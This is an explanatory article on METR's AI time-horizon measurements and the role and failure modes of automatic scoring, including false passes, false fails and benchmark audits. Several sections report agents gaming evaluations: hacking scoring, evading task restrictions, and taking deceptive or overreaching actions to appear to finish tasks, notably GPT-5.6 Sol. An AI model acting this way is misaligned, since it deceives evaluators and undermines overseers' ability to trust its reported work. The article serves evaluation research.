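# Automatic scoring as an entry requirement for AI agent time-horizon tasks

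## Time horizons and the task suites that produce them

An AI agent's time horizon measures its ability by how long tasks take people. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so that it can take many steps on a task by itself. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, published its first time horizons in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has reached an unusually wide audience for a statistical graph. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the *New York Times* likened the trend to Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also credit the chart with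 helping to set off calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

METR wanted a new measure because new models solve nearly all the problems in an ordinary benchmark within a few years. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, scored by the share a model solves, and the harder benchmark that comes next has its own scale. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein described the aim as a single vertical axis for many years of progress. Human time can serve as that axis because it ranges from the few seconds a person needs for a simple multiple-choice question to the many hours needed for a software project. Rein's other reason was that models could already answer mathematics olympiad questions that very few people can, yet struggled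 with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. A scale based on how rare the necessary talent is would miss that weakness, but one based on how long the work takes might show it.

### The original tasks and the people who timed them

A task suite is the fixed set of tasks from which researchers calculate a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first suite, TH1, which contained 170 tasks from three sources.

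The largest source was HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. A typical one, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) supplied seven machine learning research tasks, each eight hours long. In one, the agent must repair a neural network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside it, after METR has scrambled them in an unknown way. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them so that it could also measure models from before 2023. In one, the model must pick out the shell script from four files named "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md".

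METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt it while being timed. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. For TH1, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no human timings for 21 HCAST tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates.

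Baseliners, like agents, start a task without prior knowledge of the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its measurements, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own pull requests (proposed changes to a code repository), and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. So a two-hour horizon could correspond to less than half an hour of a maintainer's time.

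### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran the agent about eight times on each task, and METR now runs it six times. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. On many tasks, the answer is either right or wrong. Other tasks produce a score on a continuous scale, and METR counts a run as a success if it scores at or above a threshold that represents human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the baseliners were also trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

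Each task also needs a single estimate of how long it takes a human. METR uses the geometric mean of the baseliners' times, excluding failed attempts. For three people, this is the cube root of the three times multiplied together. If two people finish in one hour and a third takes eight, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. According to Rein, METR chose the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others, and it did not want a few slow attempts to dominate the estimate.

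With these two ingredients, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human length of the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β for each agent so that the curve matches the agent's successes and failures as closely as possible. Some tasks come in families of close variants, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which keeps a large family from dominating the fit.

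The value h marks the 50% point because the two logarithms cancel when t = h. The bracket is then zero for any β, and σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With base-2 logarithms and an illustrative β of 0.6, an agent with h = 2 hours succeeds half the time on a two-hour task. On an eight-hour task, the difference in logarithms is 1 − 3 = −2, so p = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. On a half-hour task, the difference is +2 and p is about 77%.

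The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. For this agent, p is 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task's length also has to come from connected work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems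 as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

### From TH1 to the current figures

On TH1, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

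At that pace, agents would outgrow the suite. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families but keeps the same three sources and method of calculation. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR added tasks that take humans longer and removed some flawed ones. The human times are less reliable than the size of the suite might suggest. Nguyen and Fithian count about four human attempts on a typical task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

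TH1.1 could measure the best agents for only a few months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalled that the longest horizon in January was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task in the suite, it has so few failures that the task length at which its success rate drops to one half is hard to estimate. In May METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

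METR responded with TH2, a set of much longer tasks. METR reported its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that draws on reporting by The Information, the leading agents, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

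With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older pace of seven months. The figures are roughly consistent, since a horizon of twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, passes 40 hours in August. But the February figure was very uncertain, and Faisal adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "about a working week" is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

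The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. Tasks that take humans the same time differ widely in how hard they are for AI models. If a suite's tasks happen to be easy for their length, the measured horizons of all agents will be too high, but the doubling time will hardly change. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model.

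In a reanalysis from the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling times held up, changing by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's stronger baseliners tended to get the harder tasks, that could change the doubling time too, but checking for this bias would require data that METR has not released.

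A doubling may also not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the data from 228 tasks and 26 models. In their fit, difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. Current horizons are well above the flat stretch, so the finding mainly affects how to read the earlier part of the chart.

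### The entry requirement

The tasks in TH1 and TH1.1 are scored automatically, meaning that a program alone determines the result. Kwa and colleagues write of TH1 that "All tasks are automatically scored with a continuous score or binary threshold", and METR's page describes the tasks in TH1.1 as having "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated". Each task comes with instructions, a place to submit a solution, and a scoring function, the program that reads the submission and returns a score.

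The scoring function affects the time horizon by determining which agent runs and which human baseliners' attempts count as successes. Only the successful human attempts go into the task's human length. Without a scoring function, METR's standard procedure has no success rate for the agent and no measured human time, so it excludes the task from the suite.

Much paid work could not be scored automatically. METR cautions that most jobs do not consist of well-specified, algorithmic tasks, and that they tend to involve other people and measures of success that no program can compute. It is therefore unclear how well a horizon of a working week on scorable tasks describes what the same agent can do on other tasks. The agent's horizon on work in general could be shorter but growing at the same rate, or the growth rate could differ too.

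## How a program scores a long task, and how it errs

According to Kwa and colleagues, the instructions for an HCAST task run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The task also comes with starter files, typically code, data and documentation. The agent works on these files through a command line, then hands in a submission in a fixed format. The scoring function returns a number from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On many tasks, 0 and 1 are the only possible scores.

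METR walks its task writers through the scoring process with a small practice task in which they play the agent. The instructions and working files are in one folder, and the code that implements the task is in another, which an agent cannot open. The writer puts the answer, a single number, into a file called submission.txt. A program waits for this file, reads it, and prints the score, which is 1.0 if the answer is right.

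Task writers also have to test the scoring function. According to METR's *Implementation*, another page of the guide, a test puts a solution in place, submits it and checks that it gets the expected score. The solution may be complete, partial or deliberately wrong, so these tests can expose a scoring function that fails good work or passes bad work. But they only cover solutions the writer has thought of, and an agent may come up with others.

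### From a score to a pass or a fail

One of the longer HCAST tasks, cuda_backtesting, takes people about eight hours. The agent receives a Python program for backtesting, or replaying past market data to see how a series of trades would have turned out. Its goal is to make the program run 30 times faster by writing CUDA kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), without changing what the program does. A scoring function for this task has to check that the new version gives the same results and measure how long it takes to run, and neither step requires human judgment.

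Agents and human baseliners have to reach the same success threshold on an HCAST task. If the target is a 30-fold speed-up, an agent or baseliner that manages 25-fold fails. METR paid baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. The human result for an HCAST task is therefore the time that successful baseliners needed to reach a fixed score.

On RE-Bench, METR gave baseliners eight hours, told them to do as well as they could, and used their average score as the threshold for agents.

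In the embedding task, for example, the scoring function runs the repaired model on a set of web texts and measures its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The score is log(loss − 1.5), so a lower score is better. Suppose three baseliners got the loss down to 3.0, 2.7 and 2.2 (invented numbers). With natural logarithms, their scores are 0.41, 0.18 and −0.36, which average about 0.08, equivalent to a loss of 2.58. An agent would therefore succeed with a loss of 2.5 but not with 2.6.

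In this example, two of the three people score below the human-performance threshold. When the threshold is an average, some of the people whose scores went into it will usually fall below it. The RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues note may have raised their scores. For both reasons, the threshold is harder for an agent to reach than "human level" might suggest.

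A threshold also discards information. An agent that always scores just below it has a success rate of zero, while a slightly better agent may succeed every time. To check whether this distorted their findings, Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, and OpenAI's o3 was still above the long-run trend.

Because the suite has few long tasks, a handful of thresholds can still strongly affect a single agent's result. In March 2026 METR compared two successive Anthropic models on the RE-Bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in half its runs on the embedding task and a quarter on a competitive programming task, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run on both. When METR left out all tasks whose text is public, including every RE-Bench task, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were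 excluded. METR considered the successes legitimate and suspected that the drop mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

### Numerical goals for open-ended work

Kwa and colleagues describe the RE-Bench tasks as open-ended. The agent chooses its own method, and the scoring function does not compare the result with a model answer. A program can score the work anyway because the goal is a number that can always be improved. The seven original tasks have these goals:

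| Task | What the agent has to do | What the scoring function computes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for fine-tuning (further training) of a language model run faster without changing its behavior | Logarithm of the time to fine-tune on 1,000 data points |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU program that computes running totals | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion inputs |
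| Fix Embedding | Repair a model with shuffled embeddings | log(loss − 1.5) on web texts |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a large model from much smaller training runs | Loss at the predicted settings plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model from a limited set of operations | log(loss − 1.5) on web texts |
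| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small language model into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, according to another language model |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

The logarithms make equal ratios count equally. In the kernel task, cutting the running time from 100 seconds to 50 improves the score by as much as cutting it from two seconds to one. Without the logarithm, early, easy savings would dominate the score. The formula log(loss − 1.5) does the same for the distance between the loss and 1.5. Reducing the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 halves that distance, as does reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0, so both improve the score equally.

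A numerical goal also lets evaluators compare results at any point during the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 as an assistant. People using Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 runs.

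The chatbot task is scored by a language model, because whether one answer in a conversation is better than another is partly a matter of taste and no formula can settle it. The scoring function uses Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, to compare the new chatbot with two reference models, GPT-2 before any fine-tuning and a version of it fine-tuned on a standard set of instructions. The score is the new chatbot's average percentage of wins. This satisfies METR's definition, under which a task is automatically scored if "a piece of code running in the task environment determines the final score". The definition therefore excludes human judgment but allows a model's, even though any quirk in how Llama picks the better answer directly affects the score.

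### Human review and false passes

In an early call for tasks, which it had replaced by March 2024, METR asked for tasks on which success or failure would be "a real indication of ability, rather than a bug, loophole, or unexpected difficulty". A scoring function can err by passing a run whose work is not acceptable (a false pass) or failing a run whose work is acceptable (a false fail).

Some false passes come from agents that exploit the scoring. METR calls this cheating, which includes both using bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. A program cannot always detect it. One RE-Bench task allows only a limited set of operations, and Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes got around this restriction in ways that no automatic check could catch, though this did not meaningfully affect the study's results.

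METR therefore adds human review to the automatic scores. According to its time horizons page, METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the agent had a large enough token budget, since an agent that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have completed. The roughly 1,000 runs for one model could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of this review and partly because infrastructure and tasks break and need fixing. METR also recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to check for cheating.

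False passes are common enough on long tasks to matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined the most capable agents at several AI companies. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, according to the summary in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". It adds that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them.

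Metavert concludes that cheating inflates the long-task end of the curve. This is true of the raw scores, but METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure, so only cases that reviewers missed should inflate the published horizons. The number of missed cases is unknown, so the figure is a minimum.

Reviewers also have to decide what a detected case says about an agent's ability, and this decision can change the result more than any other step in the scoring. METR (2026) ran into the problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways from the same runs:

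| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

If an agent cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong agent's horizon.

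METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also cautioned that the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts in the agent's setup and the exact wording of the task, so part of the difference between models may come from the test conditions.

### False fails in SWE-bench Verified

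METR has a person complete each task at least once to confirm that it is possible. This also shows that the scoring function accepts at least one solution, though it might still reject other correct ones. Outsiders have little opportunity to check, because METR keeps about 85% of TH1.1 tasks private so that models do not learn them in training.

The most detailed evidence on false fails comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 software problems. Kwa and colleagues used it to check their trend, but it is not part of METR's suite. Each problem comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, together with the change that resolved it. The agent sees the issue and the code as it was before the change, but not the tests that will score its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already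 pass on the old code and check that the agent has not broken anything else. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

Programmers originally wrote many of these tests to check one particular change, so a different but correct change can fail them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an example on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If an agent sensibly reorganizes some code and renames a function, a test that uses the old name will fail.

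OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older collection of problems. Three experienced software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10% of those 500 were still faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) suggests that this estimate was too low. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solution details that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions it had not asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

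In one problem with overly strict tests, the agent had to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original programmer created but which is not in the problem description. A correct solution without a function of that name therefore fails before any test runs. Another problem came from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

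The 59.4% refers to the 138 audited problems, which were more likely than the others to be faulty because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. Even if every unaudited problem was sound, the 82 faulty ones make up about 16% of the full 500. An agent that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published result at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so much of the remaining gap to 100% may have been due to the tests.

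Some models passed flawed tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's published release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts. Passing such a test shows that a model has seen the material before, and an equally able model that had not would fail.

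OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement and then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

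This second audit found errors in both directions. Besides strict tests and vague descriptions, it found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. An agent that isn't trying to cheat can therefore miss part of what such a task asks for and still pass. Code that passes may also have faults that the tests don't cover but that would lead a maintainer to reject it.

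The leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, then only about 70% were sound, so the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Tests that checked too little could account for many of these passes.

### How scoring errors move a time horizon

False passes generally make an agent's horizon too long, and false fails make it too short. As a rough example, suppose an agent appears to succeed on half of tasks of a certain length, but 16% of those successes are false. Its real success rate is then 42%. On a logistic curve with the same illustrative slope as before (β = 0.6 with base-2 logarithms), correcting for this would shorten the 50% horizon by about 30%. The effect can be much larger for agents near the limit of the suite, where the estimate depends mostly on a few long tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest of the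 three results was at least 24 times the lowest.

Errors on very short tasks can have the opposite effect. METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, so each run adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the curve gave its outcome. A failure adds 0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Because the fit minimizes the total penalty, failures on very short tasks flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks but also more successes on long ones.

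METR measured the effect of easy-task failures on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons by counting every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The calculation is the same whether a failure is real or comes from a faulty test, so a false fail on an easy task can lengthen a strong agent's 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon.

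Scoring errors also affect the estimate of how long a task takes humans. Only successful attempts count toward that estimate, and the bonuses gave baseliners a reason to guess quickly or give up early. If the scoring function accepts a lucky guess or incomplete work, the task appears shorter than it is. This shortens the measured horizon of every agent tested on it, while the extra successes that lenient scoring gives agents lengthen it.

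The submission format can distort measured human times even when the score is correct. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. Part of the measured length of a short task therefore comes from making it automatically scorable.

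Scoring errors hardly change the measured growth rate of horizons if they affect all agents about equally, but false passes and false fails may not. If newer agents cheat more often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and reviewers miss some of the cases, horizons will seem to grow faster than they do. False fails can make growth seem slower, because a task that rejects correct solutions lowers the scores of strong agents more than those of weak agents, which would probably have failed anyway. As agents improve, such tasks account for a growing share of their remaining failures, so the trend may flatten even though the agents are still getting better.

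## Why suites require automatic scoring

In its early call for tasks, METR preferred automatic scoring but made a scoring program optional, and it favored "a robust manually scored rubric over an unreliable auto scoring function". It wanted any manual scoring to be quick and based only on the finished result, with examples of work that deserved different scores. On the *Specification* page of its later guide for task writers, METR still asks "Manual or automatic scoring?" and how long manual scoring would take. By March 2025, though, every task in TH1 had a scoring function.

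David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, said in an interview with AXRP that METR concentrates on software, machine learning and cybersecurity partly because those abilities matter most for the risks it studies, and partly because AI developers focus on them too. He also said that a benchmark is much easier to run when code can check the output. It is hard to write a program that can tell whether a piece of fiction is good.

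Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper, wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that benchmark designers have to balance realism and diversity against the fixed cost of building tasks and the variable cost of running them. Automatic scoring raises the fixed cost, since someone has to write and test the scoring function, but it makes each further run almost free to score.

### The cost of scoring by hand

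METR runs each agent six times on each of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, or 1,368 runs per model. The table estimates what scoring all these runs by hand might cost, based on a small trial in which Kwa and colleagues had people score code changes as if reviewing pull requests. Maintainers of the code took an average of 3.5 minutes per run, and outside contractors took eight. The hourly rates are $143.61 for maintainers, which Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer, and $50 for contractors, which is METR's minimum pay for baseliners according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

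| | Maintainers | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per run | 3.5 | 8 |
| Hours for one model | about 80 | about 182 |
| Cost for one model | about $11,500 | about $9,100 |
| Hours for 26 models | about 2,075 | about 4,740 |

Manual scoring is practical for a single model. Two maintainers could score all the runs in a working week, and the evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks. Rein estimated that the human baselines for HCAST cost tens of thousands of dollars, or possibly the low hundreds of thousands, and said that creating the tasks was the most expensive part.

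However, METR pays for tasks and baselines once, while every new model's runs have to be scored. The last row assumes 26 models, the number that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed. Scoring all of them by hand would take about as long as the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind TH1, or nearly twice as long with contractors. METR also often has to restart runs, and people would have to score those again.

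The averages are also a poor guide to individual tasks. Checking a multiple-choice answer takes less than 3.5 minutes, while judging a week-long project takes far longer than judging a small code change. In the trial, contractors needed eight minutes to score changes that took baseliners about an hour and a half to write, or roughly a tenth of the time. If that ratio held for a 40-hour project, scoring one run would take four hours and scoring six runs would take 24. At $50 an hour, that is $1,200 per model for a single task.

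Creating such a task is expensive too. Before METR paused its program, it offered task writers $300 for each hour a professional would need, according to the *Introduction* to its task guide. A 40-hour task would have earned $12,000, and three successful baselines would bring the total to at least $18,000. Hand scoring would cost $18,000 after 15 models if contractors did it, or after about five if engineers did it at the higher rate.

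The one-tenth ratio may be too low for long projects. One example in METR's early call is a web app for playing an obscure variant of a board game. A person scoring it has to try every unusual situation the rules allow. METR suggested requiring the app to start from any given position, so the scorer could reach those situations quickly. As a program grows, more of its parts can interact, so the time needed to check it could grow faster than the time needed to write it.

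Cost is a good reason to score automatically by default, especially for a group that wants to test every notable release. But it does not justify excluding every task that needs a human scorer. Even if each run took a full working day to judge, an evaluator could afford to have people score the two or three leading models on a few long tasks.

### Agreement between reviewers

Reviewers may also disagree. In the same trial, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. Squaring these correlations shows that one maintainer's scores can predict about 80% of the variation in another's, while one contractor's can predict 25 to 36%. A program that runs a fixed set of tests should give the same submission the same result every time.

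The people who agreed with each other knew the code. METR could find them because the code was its own, but recruiting maintainers for every project in a varied suite would be much harder. Averaging the scores of several contractors would help. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of an average of k raters as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between two of them. With r = 0.55, the average of about seven contractors is as consistent as one maintainer. Seven contractors would need almost 1,300 hours to score one model on the whole suite, so hand scoring is much more expensive when no experts are available. The formula also assumes that their errors are independent, and averaging would not correct a mistake that all seven make because they don't know the project.

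Random disagreement between reviewers is a weaker objection to hand scoring when measuring a 50% horizon than when measuring horizons at higher levels of reliability. Suppose reviewers wrongly reverse 10% of verdicts, at the same rate for successes and failures. On tasks where the agent succeeds half the time, the errors cancel out and the measured success rate is 50%. But a true success rate of 87.5% would be measured as 80%. With the illustrative slope used earlier, the 80% horizon of an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would drop from 24 minutes to about 13.

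The errors cancel out only over many tasks, and suites have few long ones. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. If two reviewers scored such a task differently, they could arrive at very different horizons for the same agent.

A consistent score can still be wrong. The flawed pylint test in SWE-bench Verified rejects the same correct solutions every time, including some that a careful maintainer would accept. METR's original preference for a good rubric over a bad program remains sensible for tasks like this.

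### The same standard for every model

All the models on a chart that runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of 2026 need to be scored by the same standard. A fixed scoring function can provide one, and if the function is somewhat too strict or too lenient, the growth rate should hardly change. Human reviewers may change their standards over the years, and different people will end up doing the reviewing.

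As a rough calculation, suppose reviewers gradually become stricter, so that after a year they reject a tenth of the work they would once have accepted. A success rate of 50% would then be measured as 45%, and with the same illustrative slope, the measured horizon would be about a fifth too short. If the true doubling time were 3.6 months, the measured one would be about four. This error is noticeable but small compared with the difference between the recent doubling time and the older one of seven months.

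Evaluators could also check for such drift by mixing old submissions in with new ones, without telling reviewers which are which. Automatic scoring does not entirely remove the problem, because METR's published horizons depend on people who decide which runs involved cheating, and those people could also become stricter or more lenient.

### The same target for people and agents

Baseliners and agents generally work from the same instructions, and the shared target score on HCAST tasks makes the comparison fairer. Paid baseliners can also use the target to know when they are finished. A programmer who has to make a program run 30 times faster can measure the speed-up and stop. If the goal were only a "good" program, one person might stop after two hours and another might polish the code for two days, so the human time would depend partly on how demanding each person was.

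Without a clear target, people can also stop too early. In the trial with METR's own code, one contractor worked on an issue for 113 minutes and submitted a change that scored 0.25 out of 1 because it still needed corrections before a maintainer could merge it. That time doesn't directly measure how long an acceptable solution takes.

But a written rubric with examples can also tell a baseliner what counts as finished, even if a program can't check the result. RE-Bench gave its baseliners a time limit and no fixed target. An evaluator could do the same, then ask reviewers to compare the baseliners' work with an agent's without knowing which was which. Fairness requires that people and agents face the same standard, and automatic scoring is only the simplest way to achieve that.

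### Horizons at high reliability

For some work, a 50% or even an 80% success rate is of little use. In his post for METR, Kwa writes that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

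Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope measured with natural logarithms. The illustrative slope of 0.6 used earlier was for base-2 logarithms and becomes about 0.87 with natural logarithms. For p = 0.99, the bracket is 1/99, and the 99% horizon is about one two-hundredth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, and one with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than four minutes.

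These figures extend the fitted curve far beyond what the data can support. TH1 had hardly any tasks near 36 seconds, which falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. METR says the very short tasks needed to measure a 99% horizon are also harder to design and to time reliably.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. With only 30 tasks, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of passing them all, and one that succeeds 97% of the time has a 40% chance. Those results would hardly distinguish the two agents, even though the second fails three times as often. With 300 tasks, the first agent would fail three on average and the second would fail nine. Running each task six times doesn't make up for having fewer tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

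The scores would also have to be almost free of errors. Kwa requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If the scoring rejects every correct solution on 2% of tasks, no agent can succeed more than 98% of the time at any task length, and the method would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero. Something similar happened to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and that the leading models' scores have stayed between 88 and 93% since 2024.

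At this level of precision, hand scoring is hardly feasible. A suite with six length bands would need 1,800 tasks and, at six runs each, 10,800 runs per model. At the speeds measured in the trial, scoring them would take maintainers 630 hours and contractors 1,440, and reviewers who correlate at 90% would still make too many errors. Existing scoring functions are not accurate enough either. At least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, and OpenAI estimated about 30% for SWE-Bench Pro. But once someone fixes an error in a program, it stays fixed for every later run, whereas a human reviewer can make the same mistake again. METR has so far reported horizons only at 50% and 80%, but it expects a similar trend at higher levels because the trends at those two are so alike.

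### Long tasks

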